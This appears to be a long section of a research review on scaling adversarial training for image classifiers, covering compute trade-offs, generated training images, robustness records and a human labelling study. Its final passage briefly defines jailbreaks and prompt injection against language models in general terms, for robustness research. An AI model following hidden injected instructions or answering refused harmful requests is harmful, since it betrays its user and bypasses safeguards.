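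A smaller network saves compute overall when people use it often enough, because each prediction takes less compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* describes the same trade-off for language models, where a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to serve. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, one prediction takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter, one twenty-seventh of the training compute per image. Halving the 93-million-parameter network saves about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per prediction but adds about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to training. The savings offset the extra training after about 2.2 billion predictions, or 1.5 billion if the training overhead is 10%.

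WRN-82-8 is smaller and more robust than the earlier record model. It takes about the same compute to train and 70% less to run, so replacing the earlier model with it saves compute right away.

The formula is least reliable for this kind of trade. Halving the model from 93 million to about 47 million parameters would require about 660 million images to match the loss, or 14 images per parameter. The runs used to fit the formula had at most 1.7 images per parameter, though the success of WRN-82-8 suggests that the formula still works at 4.4.

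Smaller networks may perform worse than predicted. WRN-28-10 gained less than expected beyond 80 million images, so the real overhead of halving the network could be well above 14%.

### Costs outside the formula

The recommended split calls for many more images, but the formula leaves out the compute needed to generate them. Someone who followed the recommendation without any ready-made images would need about 2,600 A100 GPU-hours to sample 300 million at the speed Wang and colleagues measured. Training their WRN-70-16, which set the earlier record, took about 2,650 GPU-hours for 2,000 epochs.

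Counting the compute used to generate images changes the best split. Generating an image takes about as much processor time as training 88 million extra parameters on it, so a rough correction is to replace N · D in the budget with (N + 88 million) · D. If the earlier record's training budget also had to cover image generation, and every image were new, the additive formula would put the best split at about 180 million parameters and 100 million images. That network is nearly twice as large as the one recommended when image generation is not counted.

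Reusing images moves the split part of the way back. If each generated image is used three times, which did little harm in the WRN-28-10 experiments, the optimum is about 130 million parameters and 170 million images seen. These figures are approximate because small networks use the processors less efficiently.

Halving the network is also less attractive because generating the 370 million additional images would take about 3,200 processor-hours, more than the earlier record's entire training run. Halving it makes sense mainly for someone who can download or reuse the images.

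*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Wang and Renda, 2026) includes the compute used to generate data in a scaling law for language models. Its synthetic data consists of natural documents rewritten by another language model. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32% at 10²² FLOPs. A similar law for adversarial training would also have to fit how often images are reused, because with reuse, the number of images seen in training no longer determines the compute needed to generate them.

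Memory can also limit the choice of model size. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with 512 images per processor in each batch, but WRN-70-16 with only 128. A group with few processors may therefore be unable to train a large network at the batch size it wants, however much time it has. Using fewer images saves some storage, but not much, since 300 million uncompressed images at 3,072 bytes each take up about 0.9 terabytes.

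The formula also assumes 10 attack steps. With 3 steps, each training image requires 13 forward passes instead of 27, so the same compute covers about twice as many images. Under the additive formula, those extra images would raise the 93-million-parameter network's accuracy by about one point. A shorter attack would be worthwhile if its weaker training examples reduced accuracy by less than that. Huang and colleagues used 3 steps on ImageNet, but no one has repeated the CIFAR-10 scaling study with fewer steps.

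Another way to save compute is to attack only some of the images in each batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) chose images near the decision boundary or with the most influence on the weight updates. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a 22% reduction, although the paper describes it as nearly twofold. By the additive formula, using the saved time to train on more images would add about 0.4 points, so the method helps only if skipping attacks lowers robustness by less than that.

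### Later work

Later CIFAR-10 studies have mostly kept the data settings of Wang and colleagues rather than adopt the larger recommended datasets. Huang and colleagues, for example, used pools of at most 50 million generated images and training runs that processed at most 120 million images, counting repeats. The largest improvement has come from a different architecture.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reports that a vision transformer reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10, 1.3 points above WRN-94-16. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, beat WRN-70-16 with a third of the parameters.

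That reduction in compute is smaller than the parameter counts suggest. ViT-B/2 splits each image into 256 patches and applies nearly all its weights to every patch, so a forward pass takes roughly 46 billion FLOPs. This is still about 40% less than the 77 billion for WRN-70-16. The fitted constants can't be used to find the transformer's best size, because its compute per parameter and its learning curve both differ from a WideResNet's.

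Attempts to improve the finished WideResNet have been less successful. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a version of WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, an operation added after training that filters the network's internal features. This version scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which is below the original network's 73.71%.

This later work neither tests nor contradicts the recommended split. A direct test would be to train WideResNets of about 20, 40 and 80 million parameters, each at the earlier record's compute budget, with the same generators and the same share of real images. The smallest model would have to process more than 1.3 billion images.

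## How high robust accuracy can go

In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was still WRN-94-16, which reached 73.71% robust accuracy in 2024. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that the methods behind it will level off near 90%. In a small study by the same group, people also classified about 90% of attacked images correctly, so the remaining 10% may be impossible to classify correctly.

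### The record since 2018

The table follows selected networks trained without outside images. The accuracies are the lowest that RobustBench lists for each.

| Year | Work | Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Main change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 44.04 | – |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 53.08 | TRADES loss |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | Nearly six times the parameters |
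| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 66.10 | 100 million generated images, longer training |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | Better generated images |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | Nearly seven times the compute, more images per parameter |

The 2021 and 2023 networks were the same size and processed the same number of images, so none of the 4.6 points gained between them came from extra training compute. The 2024 record was 3.0 points higher. WRN-82-8 had already gained 0.9 of those points with about as much compute as the 2023 network, which leaves 2.1 for the additional compute. By this count, scale produced a little over a quarter of the 7.6 points gained since 2021. The gain from 2020 to 2021 is harder to attribute, because longer training only helped once there were enough generated images.

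In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. Newer results exist elsewhere, such as the vision transformer's 74.97%. By the additive scaling formula, a WideResNet would need about three times the compute used for the record to match the transformer.

Part of the remaining gap comes from errors on clean images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust models average 93.65% on these images, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. The record model gets 93.68%, so it misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images even without an attack.

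*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reported 76.63%, higher than the transformer's figure, for a network without adversarial training. The network consists of oscillators, small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment, so a disturbance in one place tends to die out. Before it learns the classes, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. This training gave an ordinary ResNet-50 almost no robustness (0.17%), while the oscillators alone gave 64.98%.

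The true robust accuracy of Habibi and colleagues' network is at most 70.59%, which is below WRN-94-16, so the reported 76.63% is not a new record. Because the oscillators start in random positions, they used the noise-averaging version of AutoAttack for their main test. They also tested the network on adversarial images designed against a ResNet-50, without access to their network, and accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attack that uses knowledge of the network should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the main attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The result is still remarkable for a network that never trained on attacked images, but it is fragile. Going from two-dimensional to four-dimensional oscillators cut robust accuracy to 0.03%.

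### The predicted limit

With perfect images, the irreducible loss in the additive formula is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues' line for converting loss to accuracy then gives

1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.898

or about 90%. For images with an FID of 1.65, the best in their study, the irreducible loss is 0.561 and the limit is about 84%. The last six points therefore depend on a perfect generator or an endless supply of real images, and no run in the study had either. These are accuracies under PGD, so the limits under AutoAttack would be about a point lower.

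The 90% figure for robust accuracy also depends on the choice of formula. The quality-limited formula has an irreducible loss of 0.52 for perfect images, which corresponds to 87% robust accuracy, while the envelope method has no limit.

Converting loss to accuracy adds more doubt. The line fits runs with losses down to about 0.73, and the limit, at a loss of 0.48, is far outside that range. At a loss of zero the line gives an accuracy of 126%, so the true relationship has to bend somewhere. If it starts to bend before the loss falls to 0.48, the accuracy limit is lower than 90%.

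Part of the irreducible loss comes from label smoothing, which taught the networks to give the right class a probability of about 90% instead of 100%. A network that did this perfectly would classify every image correctly and still have a loss of about 0.1.

### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. 25,000 H100 processors would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation. Under the additive formula, the compute would go toward training a network of 2.8 trillion parameters on 45 trillion perfect images.

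With the published constants, this run would reach 88.7%. No amount of compute would reach the study's human average of 90.46% with these constants, because that is above the formula's limit. The estimate is better read as the compute needed to come within about one percentage point of that limit.

Near a ceiling, small changes in the fit greatly change the compute required. An irreducible loss that rounds to 0.48 could be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.485. Reaching 88.7% would take about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs at the lower end of that range and about 4 × 10³¹ at the upper end. Rounding this one constant can therefore change the estimate by a factor of nearly 600, without counting any uncertainty in the exponents.

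The largest run, which set the record, used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates the curve by a factor of about 700 million. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits disagreed widely when extrapolated by a factor of 300, so the estimate can't serve as a forecast. It does support the weaker claim that WideResNets trained with this recipe are very far from 90% robust accuracy and that each further point takes much more compute than the last.

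Even that claim holds only for a fixed training recipe. Wang and colleagues, for example, reached robust accuracy far above Debenedetti and colleagues' curve by using more and better generated images.

### The human study

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack to find out whether the predicted limit reflected a flaw in the scaling law or in the benchmark. Three members of their team, working at home over several days, sorted the attacked images into the ten classes and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They later did the same with the original images. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

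On average, the three people got 64% of the attacked images right, about 25 percentage points less than on the originals. Each lost at least 21 points. GPT-4 got 44% right.

The study didn't show anyone the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly under attack. If people classified all of those correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

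Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. One image labelled "horse" had come to look like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Most of the others showed no clear object.

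Without the invalid images, WRN-94-16 scores 79.49% and the human average rises to 96.46%. The network's score is slightly inflated because only images it had misclassified were considered for removal, which could only raise its score. A fairer procedure would have people check all 10,000 attacked images and discard the invalid ones, including any that the network labeled "correctly".

### Whether the two limits have the same cause

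Bartoldson and colleagues took the match between 90.46% and the predicted limit as a sign that both come from invalid images. They show a horse that, after the weaker attack used in training, looks like something between a horse and a dog. The network has to learn to call this image a horse, and many such images could plausibly push it towards answers that people would reject.

This explanation fits the numbers less well than it seems to. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, so the limit would be about 93%. The raters also made ordinary errors. They misclassified about 11% of the 2,629 unaltered images, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 percentage points they lost.

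A match within one point is also less surprising than it looks, because the calculation counts 7,371 of the human answers as correct from the start. Even raters who guessed at random on the rest would score about 76%, so the human figure was almost certain to fall between 76% and 100%.

The human average also depends on the assumption about those 7,371 images. If people misclassified 3% of them, the average would fall to 88.2%. This could easily happen with blurry 32-by-32 pictures, but nobody has measured it.

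People were shown images designed to fool one network. An attacker who could target a person directly might do more damage, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness in the sense used for networks. They also cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made to fool a more robust network are more likely to fool people. The share of images that an attack can ruin may therefore change as networks improve, so 90% may not be a fixed ceiling.

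All three raters belonged to the team that ran the study, and none had extensive training for the task. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate, but no one appears to have published a replication with independent raters. Refitting the scaling law using only images that independent raters had found valid after the attack would test more directly whether invalid images cause the limit. If they do, the irreducible loss should fall sharply.

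The closest thing to a replication is an anecdote in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). Fort describes showing a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. The audience mostly mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attacked model had. The changes to the pictures stayed within 8/255. The model was of a different kind from WRN-94-16, so invalid images are probably not limited to one network, but two pictures can't show how common they are.

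People do much better against attacks that don't target what they see. Zimmerli and colleagues overlaid geometric patterns on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Six people classified more than 93% of the images correctly at every level of difficulty, while several models got much worse even at the easy level. On these images, nearly all of the gap between people and models is a real failure of the models.

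*CLIPure* (2025) reports 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which is already above the predicted limit. The method uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and cleans up CLIP's internal representation of an image before classifying it. The scaling law does not cover such a system, which was trained on far more data than CIFAR-10 and needs no adversarial training.

The 91.1% figure needs independent testing, because defences of this type have a poor record. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (2026) found that six recent defences for CLIP, all applied when the model is used, failed under basic attacks adapted to them. The tests in *CLIPure* include some adapted attacks. If the figure holds up, it would show that the 90% limit comes from one way of training and not from the benchmark.

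### Explanations that do not rest on scale

Some researchers think that networks fail under attack because they represent classes wrongly. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network labels as a given class, such as "cat", with at least 90% probability. People would recognise only a tiny fraction of all possible images as cats. If the network's "cat" set spreads through most of image space, every picture of a dog is close to an image in that set, and an attacker only has to find it.

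To measure the spread, they started from random noise and changed it step by step until the network was 90% sure that it saw a cat. They repeated this many times and calculated the participation ratio of the resulting images:

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. If all the variation lies in one direction, d is 1, and if it is equal in all 3,072 directions, d is 3,072. For real CIFAR-10 images of one class, d is about 10. For a WRN-28-10 with ordinary training, it is about 3,060.

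A simple model shows why this could matter. The expected squared distance from a random point to a d-dimensional region in a D-dimensional space includes a term (D − d)/6. Each direction in which the region has no width adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as d grows. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3, so the model shows the direction of the effect but doesn't explain why such small attacks work.

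Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks from RobustBench. As they had predicted, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, some 25 times the value for real images. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, searches starting from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a few of the lowest-dimensional classes. In most other regions, they produced only more noise.

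The correlation is weak evidence because the sampling method itself produces part of it. A fragile network assigns 90% probability to "cat" after only a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are nearly the same as that noise, which varies about equally in every direction. A robust network requires a much larger change, so its samples depend more on what it has learned. Robust networks also usually assign the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on real test images, so a 90% threshold shrinks their regions further.

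Scale could also be a remedy under this hypothesis. Several of the 18 networks became robust through large size and millions of generated images, and their regions shrank even though their training didn't target dimension. Extra compute may be a slow way of shrinking these regions. Testing the hypothesis as an alternative to scale would require reducing the dimension directly, at fixed compute, and checking whether robust accuracy rises.

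*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested whether more human-like networks are more robust, as they should be if the problem is that networks see differently from people. It scored 144 ImageNet models on 105 benchmarks, which compare models with primate brain recordings or human behaviour, or test them on recognition tasks such as identifying distorted images. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 6% of the differences in robust accuracy under the weakest attack, which changed pixel values by at most 0.25/255, and almost none under an attack of 1/255.

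Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness, especially those that measure how models process texture. Models that could still recognise an object after its overall shape had been broken up tended to be less robust. With 105 benchmarks, a few will correlate with robustness by chance, and all the attacks were much weaker than the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Hoak and colleagues' results therefore give little support to the idea that models become robust by resembling human vision in general, though particular features of it might help.

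Feng, Linsley and colleagues found in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* that as models became more accurate on ImageNet, fooling them took larger changes to the image, but those changes fell less and less on the parts that people rely on. Adversarial training increased both the size of the changes needed and their overlap with those parts, but the models lost some ImageNet accuracy. Harmonization, which trains a model to attend to the same parts of an image as people do, also increased both, and the models kept their accuracy.

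## Evidence from other image datasets

Generated images have raised robust accuracy on every other image dataset in the main published tests, but the gains range from almost nothing to nearly ten percentage points. The largest gains depended on generators or networks already trained on additional real photographs.

### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

CIFAR-100 has as many 32-by-32-pixel training images as CIFAR-10, but divides them into 100 classes of only 500 images each. Wang and colleagues trained models with EDM-generated images for this dataset and for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and tested them against the usual 8/255 attack.

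| Dataset | Network | AutoAttack accuracy with 1 million generated images (%) | With 50 million (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 35.65 (400 epochs) | 38.83 (1,600 epochs) | 3.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 38.69 (400 epochs) | 42.67 (2,000 epochs) | 3.98 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 61.85 (800 epochs) | 64.01 (1,600 epochs) | 2.16 |

The runs with larger pools also lasted longer and used larger batches, so we can't tell from the table how much variety helped and how much longer training did. Between the same two settings, WRN-28-10 gained 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the images it processed.

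On CIFAR-100, the long run of WRN-28-10 narrowly beat the short run of WRN-70-16, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ training FLOPs instead of 4.2 × 10¹⁹. With the same settings on CIFAR-10, the smaller network led by 1.6 points. Model size therefore seems to matter somewhat more with 100 classes, but training the smaller network for longer was still the better use of compute. The comparison slightly favors the smaller network because it also had the larger pool of synthetic data.

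Correct labels may matter even more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. When Gowal and colleagues added a million DDPM images, WRN-28-10's robust accuracy rose by 2.5 points there, compared with 6.3 on CIFAR-10. The classifier that labelled those images was only 80% accurate on the CIFAR-100 test set, whereas EDM's images come with labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the classifier that labelled the DDPM images (%) | FID, DDPM to EDM | Gain in robust accuracy from EDM images (points) |
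|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.5 | 4.89 to 1.39 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0 | 5.58 to 2.09 | 4.84 |

FID fell by 3.5 on both datasets, but the gain for WRN-28-10 was five times as large on the dataset with poor labels. Wang and colleagues also filtered the CIFAR-100 images by classifier confidence, which probably removed some that didn't match their class. Other differences between the training recipes could have contributed, but the pattern suggests that better labels explain much of the improvement.

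A transformer gained less on CIFAR-100 than its CIFAR-10 results would suggest. With a million generated images, Huang and colleagues got 36.52% from ViT-B/2 and 35.72% from WRN-28-10, though the transformer takes about four times as much compute per image. Their diffusion alignment method added 0.9 points for ViT-B/2 and 0.6 for WRN-28-10. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 had beaten even WRN-70-16, but with a pool of 50 million images, so transformers may need more varied images to benefit from their size.

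### TinyImageNet and what the generator has seen

TinyImageNet has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 500 training images per class, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. All the results below are for WRN-28-10 at the 8/255 limit. The first and third come from Gowal and colleagues, and the others come from Wang and colleagues.

| Generated images | Generator's training set | Epochs | Robust accuracy (%) |
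|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 400 | 21.56 |
| 1 million from EDM | TinyImageNet | 400 | 23.40 |
| 1 million from DDPM | All of ImageNet | 800 | 26.66 |
| 1 million from EDM | All of ImageNet | 400 | 31.30 |

An EDM generator that had seen only TinyImageNet added 1.8 points. One that had seen all of ImageNet added 9.7.

Part of that difference comes from extra real data. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 photographs per class, so the second generator learned from about two and a half times as many photographs of the 200 relevant classes, plus a million photographs of other classes. Some of that information reaches the classifier through the generated images. The 31.30% result therefore belongs with experiments that add outside photographs, and doesn't show what a generator can learn from a small training set.

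The ImageNet generator may also be a better model, and the classifier's batches contained 20% real images instead of 40%. One could separate these effects by training the same generator on both datasets, or by adding the missing ImageNet photographs directly to the classifier's training set. One would also have to check that the generator had not seen any of the test images.

If real images are this scarce, generating more synthetic images from a model trained on them is unlikely to close the gap. Training the generator on more photographs seems likely to help more than using a larger pool of synthetic images or a larger classifier.

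### Generated images on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, and networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels. The standard attack limit is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10, so accuracies on the two datasets are not comparable.

Gowal and colleagues added 5 million images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and kept 80% of each batch real.

| Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy without generated images (%) | With them (%) | Gain (points) |
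|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 42.57 | 42.75 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 40.04 | 42.31 | 2.27 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 44.44 | 45.30 | 0.86 |

They took the small gain for ResNet-50 as support for their theory that a network needs enough capacity to benefit from an imperfect generator. This evidence is weak because the two networks' gains differ by 0.7 points at 200 epochs, and that difference depends on four noisy training runs.

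The effect of training length is clearer. Generated images helped less in the longer run, whereas on CIFAR-10 they became more valuable as training got longer. A CIFAR-10 network trained without generated images soon overfits, so extra epochs don't help. ResNet-152 was still improving on real photographs alone, gaining 4.4 points between 100 and 200 epochs, so there was less overfitting for generated images to reduce. They may have helped more in the shorter run because they are easier to learn from. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found diffusion-generated images easier to classify than real ones.

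ResNet-50 also beat ResNet-152 when the smaller network trained for twice as long, by 2.5 points without generated images and 0.4 with them. One pass through ResNet-152 takes nearly three times as much compute, so the longer ResNet-50 run still used about 30% less. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, in which large networks did not use their full capacity when trained too briefly.

Newer generators have helped more. Huang and colleagues generated 4 million images with LightningDiT, a diffusion transformer, and trained two networks of just under 90 million parameters for 100 epochs.

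| Network | Robust accuracy without generated images (%) | With them (%) | With generated images and diffusion alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.40 | 54.34 | 56.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.62 | 54.88 | 55.53 |

The generated images alone added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and 3.3 for the vision transformer. Repeated runs varied by at most about half a point, so both gains are real. The reason they are so much larger than the gains in 2021 is less clear, because the generator, the loss and the networks had all changed.

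Both networks also started from DINOv3, a model that had already learned general visual features from a huge collection of other photographs. In a separate test, ViT-B/16 reached 48.06% when it started from random weights. Starting from DINOv3 added nearly seven points, about twice as much as the generated images did.

These pools are much smaller relative to the real data than those used for CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images provides 1,000 for every real image, while the ImageNet experiments used three or four. Matching the CIFAR-10 ratio on ImageNet would take more than a billion generated images, each with about 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

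### Getting more from the same photographs

Much of the progress on ImageNet has come from better use of the original photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) started with 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights and added three improvements in turn. They replaced the random weights with those of an ordinary classifier already trained on ImageNet, added heavy data augmentation, which mixes, recolours and partly erases images, and extended adversarial training to 300 epochs.

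| Robust accuracy after each change (%) | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation | 37.6 | 34.4 |
| Start from an ordinary classifier | 42.2 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

Both networks in the table use a "convolutional stem", a few small convolution layers that replace the usual step of cutting the image into patches. The stem improved robustness in most cases and added very little compute.

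Heavy augmentation improved ConvNeXt-T by 5.3 points but did not improve the transformer. The ConvNeXt-T gain was about as large as the gain that the larger ConvNeXt-B later got from 4 million generated images. Heavy augmentation doesn't require a generator, but it does require a good starting point, since training with it from random weights failed.

Starting adversarial training from an ordinary classifier uses no extra photographs, but it does use compute. With the two attack steps used here, an adversarial epoch takes a little over twice as much compute as an ordinary one, so the 100 ordinary epochs for networks with the new stem took nearly as much compute as their first 50 adversarial epochs. For other architectures, Singh and colleagues could download a trained classifier.

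Training the six networks six times as long added between 2.0 and 5.7 points, with the ConvNeXts gaining the least. That is 0.8 to 2.2 points per doubling of training time.

The larger models, ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L, allow a rare comparison at nearly equal compute. ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters, processed 320 million images in adversarial training and reached 56.3%. ConvNeXt-L, with 198 million parameters, processed only 128 million images and reached a higher 57.7% with about 10% less compute. However, these compute figures exclude ordinary pre-training, which takes more compute for the larger network and could make its total higher.

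The 56.3% is also two percentage points higher than Huang and colleagues got from ConvNeXt-B with generated images but without alignment. Singh and colleagues trained 2.5 times as long and used no generated images.

### Scaling up with real photographs

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest adversarial training runs on photographs. Its method, AdvXL, saves compute by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage trains the network on shrunken images, typically 112 by 112 pixels, with attacks of only one or two steps. The short second stage uses full-size images and three attack steps.

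Experiments on ViT-B/16 tested each saving. Shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three halved the stage's compute without lowering accuracy. The second stage was essential, since accuracy without it was only 39.3%. A one-step attack may therefore be enough for most of training.

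With these savings, they could vary network size, data and training length on a scale no one had tried before. The web datasets LAION-400M and DataComp-1B have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, using a text encoder from CLIP-style training. The compute totals in the table below appear to count only forward passes, so they can be compared with each other but not with the CIFAR-10 figures.

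| Network | Photographs added to ImageNet | Images processed | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 294 million | 0.5 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 294 million | 1.7 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 294 million | 5.7 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 294 million | 1.7 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 827 million | 3.4 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 827 million | 8.1 | 60.5 |
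| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.6 billion | 8.8 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.2 billion | 38.6 | 68.2 |

Replacing repeated photographs with new ones improved ViT-L/16 by 1.4 points at the same training length. Training longer on the larger set, using twice the compute, added another 2.2 points.

A larger network helped more when it was trained for longer on more data. On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute and added 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same step added 2.2 points. The additive formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 leaves out this kind of interaction. The AdvXL runs don't show whether the larger gain came from more varied photographs or from longer training, since the runs with ImageNet-21K had both.

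Two runs with nearly the same compute suggest that processing more images helps more than using a larger model. ViT-L/16 processed 2.6 billion images and scored 1.7 points higher than ViT-H/14, which processed 827 million. The smaller model was also trained on a much larger set of photographs, so part of its lead may come from more varied data.

The best architecture also changed with scale. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone, but ConvNeXt-L trailed ViT-L/16 by 3.7 points with LAION-400M. A rule for dividing compute that is fitted to one architecture at a small scale may therefore lead to the wrong choice of architecture at a large scale.

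The final AdvXL model, a transformer with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on DataComp-1B. The best earlier model reached 59.6% with a twelfth of the compute. The gain came from both the added compute and a thousandfold increase in real photographs, so it is weak evidence of how generated images would perform in place of real ones.

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of synthetic data and the size of the model on ImageNet. They reached a record 71.54%, half a point above AdvXL. The training loss began to oscillate, and the networks overfitted to the attack until changes to the training strategy reduced the problem. On CIFAR-10, a large enough pool of generated images had prevented overfitting on its own. The new record suggests that synthetic data can help even the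 strongest ImageNet models. It doesn't establish that generated images can replace a billion photographs, because the two records may differ in much besides the source of the images.

### Comparing models that already exist

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 released vision models, and their results seem at first to strongly support using larger networks. Attack success, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an attack, fell by 13.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters but by only 3.2 points per tenfold increase in data.

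However, larger models also tend to have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59 on a logarithmic scale). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of model size barely changed, at 12.5 points, while the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points.

Even the joint fit can't show the effect of moving compute from one factor to the other, because the models also differ in other ways, including how carefully their training images were selected. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that rate but didn't match it. But among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. An average over all 36 models doesn't show either pattern.

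The attacks were also different. They covered photographs with geometric patterns, shifted their colours, added objects or changed their style, without using the model's gradients or limiting how far a pixel could change. Most of the 36 models had ordinary training, and networks trained that way usually have almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Resistance to visible patterns doesn't show how adversarial training would respond to a larger network or more data. The size of a training set also doesn't measure how often a model saw each image.

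### Which CIFAR-10 findings have been tested elsewhere

| Finding on CIFAR-10 | Evidence from other datasets |
|---|---|
| Generated images raise robust accuracy | Confirmed on all four datasets, with much smaller gains on TinyImageNet unless the generator has seen ImageNet |
| Better generators help more | Supported on CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet, but no one has varied the quality of a single generator |
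| Longer training needs a larger pool | Runs with larger pools did better on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but they were also longer |
| A small network with a long run can beat a large one with a short run | Supported on CIFAR-100 and by the ResNets on ImageNet, but not by the ConvNeXts |
| Model size and images seen should grow at nearly the same rate | Not tested |
| Robust accuracy levels off near 90% | Not tested |

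Testing the allocation rule on ImageNet would require a grid of network sizes and training lengths with one generator and one recipe. A single 100-epoch run of a base-sized network takes about 130 hours on one H100 processor, based on the times Huang and colleagues report. A grid of 232 such runs, as many as in the CIFAR-10 study, would take about 31,000 processor-hours, not counting the extra time to train larger networks or generate hundreds of millions of images.

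## Evidence from language models

Adversarial training can also make language models harder to attack, but it is a much smaller part of their total training. A CIFAR-10 network usually starts adversarial training from random weights, whereas a language model is first pretrained to predict text on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, with adversarial training as a short stage at the end. A larger language model therefore also needs more pretraining compute, unless pretrained weights are already available.

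### Attacks on text

An image attack can change every pixel value slightly, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so attackers of language models add or rewrite text instead. In a jailbreak, they try to get the model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while doing a task for its user. No standard limit exists like the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, so studies restrict the attacker in different ways, for example by allowing only ten added tokens.

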